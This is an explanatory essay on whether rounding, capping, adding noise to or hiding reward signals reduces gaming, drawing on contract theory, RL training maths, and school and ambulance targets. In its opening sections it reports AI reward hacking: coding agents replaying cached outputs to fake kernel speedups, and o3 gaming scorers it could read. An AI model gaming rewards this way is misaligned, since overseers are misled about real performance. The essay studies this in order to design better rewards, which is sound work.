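# When deliberately coarse or noisy reward signals produce better agent behavior

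## What reward precision is and why more of it usually helps

A reward signal is the score a designer uses to train a machine-learning system or pay a worker. It usually stands in for something harder to measure, and an agent that pursues the score hard enough tends to find ways of raising it that the designer never wanted. The obvious remedy is to measure more precisely. Economists and machine-learning researchers have also studied making the signal less precise on purpose by rounding it, capping it, adding random error to it, or hiding how much each part will count. This sometimes produces better behavior, but often it only slows learning.

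*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a project that used AI coding agents to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do a language model's arithmetic on a graphics chip. The score was an exact measure of how many times faster a new kernel ran than a reference version, and it counted only if the kernel's outputs were correct. In early runs on one kernel, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. The benchmark reused the same memory locations for its inputs across timing runs, and the agents had written a kernel that computed the answer once, stored it, and then returned the stored copy. Every output passed the correctness check. The project eventually produced a genuine kernel for that job that ran 92.68 times faster than the reference.

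Such tricks are common enough that benchmarks need to check for them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions, 14.5% of the total, as exploits. The most common exploit was computing at lower numerical precision than the task required, and 67 submissions replayed stored outputs.

A coarser measure of speed might not have helped. Rounding each speedup to the nearest whole number would have changed nothing. A pass mark at 50 times faster would have given the stored-answer trick and the genuine kernel the same reward, but the trick would still have been much less work.

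### Four ways to weaken a signal

The *proxy reward* is the measured score on which an agent is trained or paid. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, which here is a kernel that runs fast on inputs it has never seen. *Gaming*, which machine-learning researchers also call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward without serving the true objective. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines it formally. A policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the proxy reward is hacking if some other policy has a strictly lower proxy reward and a strictly higher true reward. Because both inequalities are strict, the definition no longer applies if a designer rounds the scores so that the gamed policy and the honest one tie, but the tie doesn't push the agent toward the honest policy.

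Rounding of this kind is a form of *coarsening*, which means merging different scores into fewer levels. Pass marks and grades also coarsen scores. A cap is a special case that merges every score above the ceiling. Coarsening changes how the proxy reward ranks actions.

*Independent noise* is random error that does not depend on anything the agent does, given the true quality of its behavior. If every timing in the kernel project had carried a random error of up to 20% in either direction, the stored-answer trick would still have beaten the genuine kernel every time. An error that averages to zero doesn't change the average reward of any action, so an agent that maximizes average reward has the same best action and just needs more samples to find it. *Systematic error* depends on some feature of the behavior. The kernel benchmark had this fault, because it mismeasured any program that stored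 its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, makes the same distinction. Training can teach a policy to trigger or avoid a systematic error, because something in the response causes it. A policy can't learn to do this with random errors, which mostly just slow training down.

*Opacity* leaves the agent uncertain, when it acts, about how its performance will be weighted, though the score itself can be exact. METR, an organization that tests frontier AI systems, reports suggestive evidence in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scorer more than 43 times as often on one set of tasks, where it could read the entire scoring function, as on another set. But METR allows that the difficulty of the tasks or the software around the model may explain the gap. In the set with less gaming, every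 task also capped the score at 1 and many gave only two possible scores, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of opacity from that of coarseness.

Finally, a designer can leave the signal alone and optimize it less, which is called *mild optimization*. A quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. People often confuse mild optimization with adding noise to the reward because both involve randomness. An agent with a noisy reward still tries to maximize the same objective, whereas a quantilizer deliberately settles for less than the maximum.

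### The case for precision

The general argument for precise signals is strong and comes from contract theory. In what economists call a moral hazard problem, a principal (such as an employer) hires an agent whose effort she cannot observe and pays according to a measured outcome. Luck also affects the outcome, so the agent's pay is risky, and a risk-averse agent will want compensation for bearing that risk. Noise in the measure therefore raises the principal's costs.

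Suppose the principal already observes an outcome *x* and could also observe a second signal *y*. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that adding *y* to the contract can make both sides better off exactly when *y* carries information about effort that *x* does not. This is the informativeness principle. The signal *y* is worthless only if

$$f(x, y \mid e) = g(x \mid e)\, h(y \mid x),$$

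where *f* is the joint probability of the two signals given effort *e*. The right-hand side has effort in the first factor only. For anyone who has seen *x*, in other words, the odds of the various values of *y* are the same whether the agent worked or slacked.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairer paid by how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also stop because of a component outside the repairer's control, so a record of which component failed allows a better contract. However noisy *y* is, it can improve the contract if it carries some information about effort, because the principal can put very little weight on it. The principal pays slightly more when *y* points to effort and slightly less when it does not, keeping average pay unchanged. For small enough adjustments, the extra risk is negligible next to the gain in incentive. The same theorem rules out paying by lottery.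 If *y* is pure noise, the principal saves money by replacing the gamble with a sure payment that the agent values equally.

Under the informativeness principle, a coarse contract does no harm if the detail it discards is uninformative about the agent's behavior. For example, if a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss carries no information about care, and a risk-neutral insurer should charge a flat deductible. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that a standard textbook counts the principle among the few general results in the moral hazard literature.

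A second argument applies directly to deliberate blurring. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other by relabelling or randomizing, without further information about what the agent did. Rounding a score and adding random error to it are both garblings. A designer who has the exact score and can commit to any contract can always blur the score herself and pay based on the result. She can therefore achieve anything with the exact score that she could with the blurred one, so blurring cannot make her better off.

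Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, works this out for general contracts, with an example that shows how much a coarser report can cost. A project turns out "left" or "right", and a worker can make "right" certain through full effort, at a personal cost of 1. The firm sees only a report. In the detailed version, the report is strong or weak with equal chance, and strong reports are correct 80% of the time and weak ones 60%. The coarse version omits the strength and is correct 70% of the time. Suppose the worker is indifferent to risk and the firm cannot levy fines. With the detailed report, the firm gets full effort most cheaply by paying a bonus of 6.67 for a strong "right" and nothing otherwise, which costs 2.67 on average. With the coarse report, it has to pay 5 for any "right", which costs 3.50 on average. Merging only the two weak reports into a single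 "no verdict" costs the firm nothing, because the best contract already ignored them, but no merger saves it money.

Xia cites one known exception in this setting, a 1982 example by Frøystein Gjesdal. In it, the agent's choice of action changes its attitude to risk, and adding pure noise can help. This seems unlikely to apply to a training algorithm that only maximizes average reward.

### What the argument assumes

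The textbook case for paying on a precise score has a single task in view. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, describes a salesperson whose sales are perfectly measurable and whose effect on the firm's reputation is not. If the two compete for the salesperson's time, the firm should weaken the incentive on sales, because that makes attention to reputation less costly. If time is all that matters and nothing measures reputation at all, the best incentive on sales is none, however exact the sales figures. (A firm can also keep its staff guessing about which task will count, which is a form of opacity.)

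The case for precise rewards also assumes that the agent cannot manipulate the measure. In Holmström's simplest model of manipulation, measured output is the sum of two activities, and the principal values only one of them. The model has no noise, yet strong incentives still produce waste. Holmström's real-world example is Wells Fargo, whose managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales goals. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this branch of contract theory to AI systems, where it describes the structure of the performance metric as uniquely transparent.

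The garbling argument also depends on the freedom to write any contract. Holmstrom noted in 1979 that if a firm limits itself to certain contracts, such as linear ones, an informative signal may bring no improvement. Machine learning often has this limitation, because the training code pushes up whatever number the scorer produces, as if the only permissible contract paid a fixed rate per point. A designer who caps that number changes the contract but loses no information, because the exact score is still in the logs. Much of the apparent case against precision is therefore a case against rewarding agents in proportion to a precise score, which does not follow from Holmstrom's theorem. Blunt contracts cause problems too. For example, a salesperson who has already earned the month's bonus has an incentive to delay the next sale until the new month.

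### How a score trains a language model

A language model's policy is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The scorer may be a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score responses, usually from human comparisons of pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard assumption that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The scorer may also be a *verifier*, a program or model that gives a reward of 1 to responses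 it marks right and 0 to those it marks wrong. Verifiers sometimes reward a wrong response (a false positive) or fail to reward a right one (a false negative), as when a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

Because either scorer can be wrong, designers commonly add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) With weight β on the penalty, the policy that best trades reward against cost is

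$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where *x* is now the prompt, *y* the response and *r* its score. The exponential is worth a little arithmetic. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely and whose scores differ by 0.1. If β is 0.1, the trained policy favors the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1. If β is 0.02, the ratio is about 148 to 1. Under a weak penalty, then, a small error in the score can decide almost completely what the model does.

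Many of the experiments on blunted rewards use one particular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The model answers the same prompt *G* times, and the algorithm gives each response an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a verifier grades four responses and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58.

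If a reward model instead scores four responses 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the advantages are the same, +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation has turned a difference of 0.01, which may well be an accident of how the reward model learned, into a training signal as strong as the one that separated right answers from wrong ones.

Rounding those scores to one decimal place makes all four 0.7. Every response then equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes no gradient, so the algorithm has no direction in which to adjust the model. *ExTra* (2026) proves that this holds for any group with equal rewards, except that a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the model toward the reference policy. Ties are common even without rounding. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows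 that with right-or-wrong rewards, a group of $G$ responses has identical rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, the paper finds that 44% of groups of eight would be tied in this way. Rounding a reward model's scores creates more ties, including some where the erased differences in score reflected real differences in quality.

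## Pay contracts that hide which task will count

Most jobs combine several tasks, and a pay contract affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the narrow skills on the exam. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, even gave students the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

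In the model, an agent divides effort among tasks and each measure of performance includes some luck. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured unit. The contract is worth as much to the agent as a sure payment of

$$\text{expected pay} - \text{cost of effort} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r \times \text{variance of pay},$$

where *r* measures aversion to risk. If the cost depends only on total effort, the tasks compete, and a higher rate on one draws effort away from the rest. An employer can protect a task by paying for it, but that becomes expensive if the measure is very noisy and impossible if there is no measure. What remains is to lower the rates on the competing tasks, if necessary to a flat wage, as with Holmström's salesperson. (This assumes that people on a flat wage still do a reasonable amount of work.) Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why a magazine might pay a freelance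 writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker has the easily measured tasks and strong incentives while another has the remaining tasks and weak ones.

The evidence that workers respond as the theory predicts is mixed, according to Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012). They set out conditions under which piece rates can raise both quantity and quality above what a fixed wage achieves.

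Weak incentives also reduce effort on the measured task. An alternative is to keep the incentives strong but hide which tasks they will reward. Jeremy Bentham proposed this for civil service examinations in 1830, reasoning that candidates who cannot predict the questions have to learn the whole syllabus. *U.S. News*, by contrast, disclosed the weights in its law school rankings (40% for reputation, 25% for selectivity, 20% for job placement and 15% for faculty resources), and schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

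Both examples come from *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), which shows when the benefits of this kind of opacity outweigh its drawbacks.

### Why open contracts fail

A firm hires a worker for two tasks. One is easier than the other, and only the worker knows which. With efforts $e_1$ and $e_2$, the cost to a worker who finds task 1 easier is

$$c_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + \lambda e_2)^2,$$

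and for a worker who finds task 2 easier the λ moves to the other task. The number λ is at least 1 and gives the relative cost of the harder task. The firm considers the two types of worker equally likely. Its benefit is

$$\frac{\delta \min(e_1, e_2) + \max(e_1, e_2)}{\delta + 1},$$

so a large δ means that the neglected task matters most. If δ is greater than λ, an even split is best for the two parties together.

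If λ = 1.25, δ = 3 and the firm pays 1 per unit on either task, a worker who finds task 1 easier does one unit of it and none of task 2, earning 1 at an effort cost of 0.5. For the same effort cost, the worker could have done 0.44 units of each task, but would have earned only 0.89. The firm's benefit is 0.25, compared with 0.44 from the even split.

A firm that knew the worker's type could fix this by paying 1.25 per unit on the harder task. Every division of effort with the same cost would then earn the same pay, so the worker would have no reason to neglect either task. (The paper assumes that an indifferent worker does what the firm prefers, which favors open contracts.)

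A firm that does not know the worker's type can't solve the problem by offering both formulas and letting the worker choose. The worker who finds task 1 easier will choose the formula that pays 1.25 for task 1 over the one that pays extra for task 2. A unit of easy work then earns 1.25 instead of 1, and the worker does nothing else. Raising the base salary on the intended formula doesn't help, because any formula that pays extra for task 2 is worth even more to somebody who finds task 2 easy. A salary high enough to attract the intended worker therefore attracts the wrong one as well. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open contracts with fixed rates can get both types to work on both tasks. The firm has to accept specialization from both types, or get balanced work from one type and overpay the other.

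The failure is also abrupt. If the tasks are exactly equally hard for the worker, a single open contract with equal rates can produce an even split of effort. But once the worker has even a slight private preference, the firm's best achievable payoff drops by a fixed amount, provided the firm cares enough about balance.

### How a coin toss balances the work

Now suppose the firm commits to tossing a fair coin, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work. If the coin lands heads, the firm pays a rate β on task 1 and a smaller rate *k*β on task 2. If it lands tails, the firm swaps the two rates. *k* lies between −1 and 1, and the lower it is, the more the worker's pay depends on the toss.

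In the simplest version, *k* is zero and only one task earns anything. To keep the worker's effort cost at 0.5 in the example, the firm has to set β at 2.25. A worker with risk aversion *r* = 1 then does 0.50 units of the easier task and 0.40 of the harder one. The firm's benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.43, close to the 0.44 it would get from a perfectly even split.

Apart from luck in the measurement, the worker is paid 1.12 if the coin toss selects the easier task and 0.90 if it selects the harder one. An extra unit of money is worth more to the worker when pay is lower, so the worker gives more weight to the case where the harder task counts. With the paper's utility function, the worker behaves as if the harder task had a 56% chance of counting and the easier one 44%. Multiplying these chances by the rate of 2.25 gives effective rates of 1.25 for the harder task and 1.00 for the easier one,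 which the firm would have chosen if it had known the worker's type. For a worker of the other type, the same coin toss swaps these rates between the two tasks, so the firm never has to find out each worker's type.

The general formula for the gap between the two efforts is

$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)} \ln\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda},$$

as long as *k* is below 1/λ and the worker does some of both tasks. Risk aversion is in the denominator. At *r* = 0.2 the worker in the example does 0.72 units of the easier task and 0.22 of the harder one. Below about *r* = 0.1 the harder task gets nothing at all.

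The firm has to compensate the worker for two kinds of risk, the toss and measurement error. The toss costs about 0.006 in the example, because a worker who has balanced the work earns nearly the same either way. Measurement error costs more, because pay now depends on one noisy measure at more than twice the old rate, instead of being spread over two. If each measure has a variance of 0.02 and the errors are unrelated, this risk costs 0.051, compared with 0.020 under the open contract with equal rates. Raising *k* spreads the pay over both measures again, but it also weakens the incentive to balance. In this example the firm gains about 0.18 in benefit and pays about 0.04 more for risk.

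### When the coin toss is worth its cost

Ederer and colleagues identify three environments in which tossing a coin to decide which task counts works better than any menu of contracts that discloses this in advance, provided the firm places enough value on balanced effort across tasks. The results hold in the limit and in cases close enough to it.

- The worker's private preference between the tasks is weak (λ is just above 1). Balancing then costs the worker very little, so a small difference between the two pay formulas is enough.
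- The worker is very risk-averse and the measures are precise. The worker balances almost completely to avoid the gamble, which leaves little risk to compensate.
- Spreading pay over both measures has no advantage, because the errors in the two measures are almost perfectly correlated or nearly absent. The firm can then make the formulas as different as it likes.

In each case the firm does almost as well as if it had known the worker's type. Numerical calculations away from the limits give similar results. For instance, doubling risk aversion from 4 to 8 while halving the variance of the errors widens the range of cases in which the toss does better.

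An open contract does better if any of the three ingredients is missing. If the firm knows which task is easier, it can pay more for the harder one. (If the tasks are equally hard, equal rates are enough.) If the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do some of both tasks, the firm pays for the extra risk without getting balanced effort. If δ is no greater than λ, specialization is efficient, so the firm shouldn't try to prevent it.

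The case for the coin toss also assumes that pay is a fixed rate per unit on each task once the coin has landed. This assumption matters a good deal for machine learning. Without it, an open contract would always do better. For any random contract, the firm could write an open one that gave the worker the same expected utility for every combination of efforts, and it would cost less because the worker would no longer need compensation for the gamble. The garbling argument in the previous section led to the same conclusion. Ederer and colleagues defend the restriction on practical grounds, since the open contract would need a complicated curved formula and people respond poorly to pay schemes they find hard to understand.

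The firm does not have to announce its odds in advance. The outcome is the same if it chooses them while the worker is deciding how much effort to put into each task. It can also wait until it has seen the results before picking the formula. A firm that wants to save money will then put the high rate on whichever task went worse, so the worker has more to lose by neglecting a task. This produces more balanced work than a coin flip and imposes less risk on the worker.

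Meyer later studied random contracts experimentally with Edoardo Gallo of Cambridge, and presented the work at Oxford in June 2021 in a talk listed on OxTalks as *Gaming and Stochastic Contracts*. In theory, such contracts reduce gaming but also somewhat reduce total effort. If the average rates stay the same, a worker who moves toward the harder task does less work overall, which is why the two rates in the example had to add up to 2.25 instead of 2.

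### Opacity that works by misleading people

A different model appears to give the opposite result on risk aversion. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) considers a firm with two divisions of equal size. Because of taxes and administration, a dollar of bonus costs the firm four times as much in one division as in the other. Employees choose a single level of effort, which determines their chance of meeting a target.

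If the firm tells each division its own bonus, its best option is to offer 1/3 in the expensive division and 4/3 in the cheap one, which yields a profit of 0.58. It can instead tell everyone that half the employees who meet the target will get 1/4 and the other half will get 2. This is true, but the firm gives the small bonus to everyone in the expensive division and the large one to everyone in the cheap division. The employees all work equally hard because they believe they have an even chance of the large bonus, and profit rises to 0.60.

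The gain depends on employees believing the description and never working out that their division determines which task will count. As employees become more risk-averse, the value of opacity falls to zero. For Ederer and colleagues, by contrast, greater risk aversion makes opacity more attractive if the cost of ordinary measurement risk stays the same.

The two results are compatible because only the worker in the two-task model can reduce the risk. That worker can remove most of it by balancing effort across the tasks, which is what the firm wants. An employee waiting to hear about a bonus has only one task, so the uncertainty does only harm, and a sufficiently risk-averse employee responds to the gamble almost as if the small bonus were certain. The worker facing the coin also knows the true odds, whereas the employee in the expensive division doesn't know that the large bonus is impossible.

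Whether a firm gains from this kind of vagueness depends on how its workers differ. In the paper's application to ride-hailing, a platform should be open with its drivers if they differ only in how much money they bring in per ride, so that those who bring in more know their effort pays. If they differ only in how much it costs the platform to pay them, it should tell them all the same vague thing.

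*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports a related effect in field and laboratory experiments. Complicated pay schemes obscured some features of the incentives, and workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would have. The extra effort improved efficiency in that setting, but it came from confusion rather than caution. An experiment in which people work harder under an obscure contract is therefore weak evidence for the coin-toss argument unless it also measures how they divide their effort between tasks.

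Neither of these effects is a promising basis for training a model. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to the rewards it receives, not a reassuring description of them. If the rewards depend on something the policy can observe, as the bonuses depend on division, the policy will usually learn the pattern with enough training.

### Responding weakly to data that people can manipulate

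A designer can also discourage gaming without hiding anything, by making less depend on the score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) studies decisions based on data that people alter because they know how the decisions work. The more strongly a decision depends on the data, the more people alter them and the less informative they become, so the decision maker should commit to underusing the data.

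A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a search engine gives each web page a score equal to its relevance plus whatever its owner has added by manipulation. Owners differ in their skill at this, and they add an amount equal to their skill times the weight *b* that the ranking puts on the score. Relevance and skill are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the engine corrects for the average amount of manipulation, the mean squared error of its estimate of relevance is

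$$(1-b)^2 + b^4.$$

The first term is the relevance left out of the ranking, and the second is the manipulation included in it. Giving the score full weight produces an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring it completely.

An engine that kept re-estimating the best weight from its latest data would settle at *b* = 0.68, with an error of 0.318. Committing to a weight of 0.59 would reduce the error by about 9%, to 0.289. But the commitment is hard to keep. The data are cleaner at 0.59 because owners manipulate less, so a statistician looking only at those data would recommend raising the weight to 0.74. If the engine raised it, the manipulation would return.

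In slides on the paper, Frankel and Kartik list Google search, Amazon's product rankings and government targeting as cases where a designer may be able to make such a commitment. Competitive lenders using credit scores differ because the market pushes them toward whatever weight fits the current data.

The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion or randomness, so it assumes less about the agent than the coin-toss argument does. The score also stays exact.

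### What carries over to trained agents

The coin toss works only if the agent is risk-averse, and a standard reinforcement learner is not. It maximizes expected reward, so if the training code draws the task weights at random, only their average matters in the long run. Ederer and colleagues show that a risk-neutral worker facing the coin toss likewise does only the easier task, just as they would under an open contract with equal rates.

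Suppose a model can write a response that scores 10 on one task and 1 on another, or a response that scores 5 on both. The designer prefers the balanced response, but the training code picks one of the two tasks at random and uses the score on that task as the reward. The lopsided response averages 5.5 and the balanced one averages 5, so training favors the lopsided one. The random draw makes the rewards noisier but doesn't change which response has the highest expected reward.

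If the reward is instead the square root of the score, the lopsided response averages 2.08 and the balanced one averages 2.24, so the balanced response earns more. The square root acts like risk aversion because each extra point adds less reward than the one before.

The random draw is then unnecessary, because the designer could score both tasks every time and average the two square roots, which gives the same 2.08 and 2.24 without the noise. This is the curved open contract that Ederer and colleagues ruled out as too complicated for people, but it is easy to implement in a training program. The square root does have to be taken for each task separately, since the square root of the averaged score would again rank the lopsided response first.

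How sharply the curve should bend depends on how far the model can push the easy score. With square roots, the lopsided response beats the balanced one again once its high score reaches 13. With logarithms, that score would have to exceed 25. Rewarding only the weaker of the two scores rules out this kind of gaming if both scores are accurate measures, but improvements on the stronger task then earn nothing. This approach resembles the version of the pay contract in which the firm chooses the formula after seeing the results. If the designer already knows which task the model neglects, fixed weights may be enough. With 60% of the weight on the second task, the lopsided response scores 4.6 and the balanced one 5.

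Taking the square root of each task's reward has no effect when tasks are pass or fail, because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. Ederer and colleagues make the corresponding point about workers whose tasks can only succeed or fail. Effort then changes the chance of a reward but not its size, so choosing the rewarded task by coin toss gives even a risk-averse worker no reason to balance effort between tasks. Many of the verifiers used to train language models give pass-or-fail rewards. A designer could still reward a response only when it passes both checks.

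Random selection is also useful when a designer has a long rubric but can check only one item per response. Drawing the item at random puts some weight on every item, whereas always checking the same one trains the agent to neglect the rest. Suppose the lopsided response scores 10 and 1 on two items, and a balanced response scores 6 on both. Always checking the first item favors the lopsided response by 10 to 6, while random checking favors the balanced one by an expected score of 6 to 5.5. Bentham's examination works partly this way. The improvement comes from covering the whole syllabus, so it would be the same for a risk-neutral learner. A designer who could check every item would do at least as well by averaging the scores.

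GRPO does not simply maximize average reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of responses. Suppose the code draws one task for a group of two lopsided and two balanced responses. On the first task, the lopsided responses earn 10 each and the balanced ones earn 5, so each lopsided response gets an advantage of +1. On the second, the lopsided responses earn 1 each and the balanced ones again earn 5, so each lopsided response gets −1. Over many draws these advantages cancel, even though the lopsided responses have the higher average reward. The division keeps the direction of each difference but removes its size, so the two tasks count equally regardless of how far apart their rewards are.

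That could reduce gaming in which a very high score on one task makes up for poor scores on several others. It would not reduce gaming spread thinly across most of the tasks. The benefit doesn't require secrecy, since the designer could compute the advantages for each task separately and add them up. If the program draws a new task for each response instead of each group, then in a large group a response with one very high score and several poor ones comes out ahead again.

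The advice to respond weakly also needs some translation. Halving every reward doesn't affect an agent that only maximizes reward, but it does affect a worker, because the smaller reward must still outweigh the effort. The KL penalty plays a similar role in training, where halving the rewards has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty's coefficient, β. GRPO removes this effect because it divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which is also halved, so every advantage stays the same. A designer using GRPO who wants a weaker response has to raise β instead.

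## Pass marks and targets in schools and ambulance services

A pass mark is about as coarse as a reward can be. Everyone below the mark gets the same reward, and everyone above it gets the same higher one, so extra effort improves the expected reward only where it might lift someone over the mark. People who know where the mark is can plan their effort around it.

Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours for five pupils, and each hour of individual help adds two marks to a pupil's exam result. The school earns credit for every pupil who passes.

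| Pupil | Mark without help | Hours needed to reach 40 | Hours needed to reach 50 | Hours needed to reach 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Ben | 38 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Cara | 46 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Dev | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ella | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the pass mark is 50, the teacher gets the most passes by giving Cara two hours and Ben six, which raises the number from two to four. Ana can't reach 50 even with all ten hours, and Dev and Ella will pass anyway, so time spent on any of them adds no passes. If the pass mark falls to 40, Ana gets eight hours and Ben gets one. If it rises to 60, Cara gets seven hours and Dev gets one, because Ben and Ana can't reach 60 even with all ten.

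A school rewarded for its average mark would gain the same 0.4 of a mark from an hour with any of the five, so it would have no reason to neglect or favor Ana. If Ella learned faster than the others, the school would spend all ten hours on Ella.

Luck in the exam makes the chance of passing rise more gradually around the pass mark. If each mark carries a random error with a standard deviation of 5, an hour of help raises Cara's chance of reaching 50 by 13 percentage points, Dev's by 3 and Ben's by 1.5, and barely changes Ana's or Ella's. With a standard deviation of 15, the gains are about 5 points for Cara, 4 each for Dev and Ben, and 1 for Ana. So independent noise does change average incentives when the reward has a step. It spreads them over more pupils and weakens the incentive to help the pupil closest to the mark.

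### Chicago's proficiency counts

From 2002, American schools were judged under the federal No Child Left Behind law largely by how many pupils reached a "proficient" standard. Chicago had introduced a similar system in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared Chicago pupils who took tests under each system with earlier pupils who took the same tests when less depended on the results. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but the least academically advantaged pupils did not gain.

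The required standard differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention toward pupils near whichever standard applied. Schools under pressure might instead have taught more of a curriculum that suits the middle of the class, but that would explain only the pattern above, not why it changed with the standard. The evidence for the shift in attention comes from test scores, not records of how teachers spent their hours.

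### Eight minutes

English ambulance services faced an eight-minute threshold for each call and another threshold for the service as a whole. The government wanted them to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. From 2002 it also published a rating of zero to three stars for each service. Under the rules for 2004–05, a service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time got zero stars for that reason alone.

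Arriving a minute sooner helps patients whether the ambulance takes more or less than eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrests that crews reached within 14 minutes. Only 6% of the patients survived to leave hospital, and the study estimated that arriving within eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%. The health inspectorate nonetheless found that ambulance staff commonly believed that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure.

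The inspectors then looked at how often each response time appeared in the records. In an accurate record, the counts fall unevenly as times get longer, with no spike or sudden drop at eight minutes. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the inspectors fitted a line to the counts between seven and eight minutes and used it to predict the number of calls between eight and nine. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside the 95% prediction interval. They concluded that staff had "corrected" late times by hand in about a third of services. One service had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded many of the times to the nearest minute, which was bad record-keeping rather than gaming.

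The false entries do not account for most of the improvement. Three of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's figure by at most 6%, compared with real gains of up to 20%. Wales set the same target without star ratings, and its service never reached 60%.

The definition of a category A call is a more serious problem. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some services classed fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as category A and others more than 50%. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms classified calls according to whether a crew could get there in time, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. A further audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed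 a call's urgency after the job to fit the time achieved. A year later auditors reported that control room staff in Wiltshire had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls. The inspectors had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders several years earlier.

Performance was worse on calls outside the main target. Star ratings did not depend on reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and each year only one service reached 75% of them that fast. A slower target for the same calls, 14 minutes in towns and 19 in rural areas, counted for a small part of the ratings. The number of services meeting it fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 7 in 2004–05, when the target lapsed for six months.

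In principle, a target can also give good performers a reason to slacken. Bevan and Hood quote an old observation about Soviet factories, that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%, because planners would then raise next year's quota. They think ambulance services likewise aimed to meet the 75% target but not exceed it. Bevan and Hamblin's figures only partly support this, because the best service stayed between 86% and 88% throughout.

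The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) reports that the eight-minute target was still in force for the most serious calls in January 2017. By then it had lost much of its medical rationale. *How scrapping targets could help ambulances*, from BBC News, gives the example of a stroke, where the patient needs to be in a properly equipped unit within an hour and it matters little whether the crew arrives in eight minutes or twelve. New standards followed that July, requiring services to average seven minutes on the most urgent calls and reach nine in ten of those patients within fifteen. Every minute saved improves an average, even on a call that is already late.

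Smoother measurement has not made the standards easy to meet. Services have consistently missed them since early 2021, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*. The measure also still omits quality and outcomes. Wankhade, Murphy and Heath told a House of Lords inquiry in *Written evidence (AES0028)* that response times still dominate the assessment of ambulance services at the expense of both.

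### Why a step invites gambling

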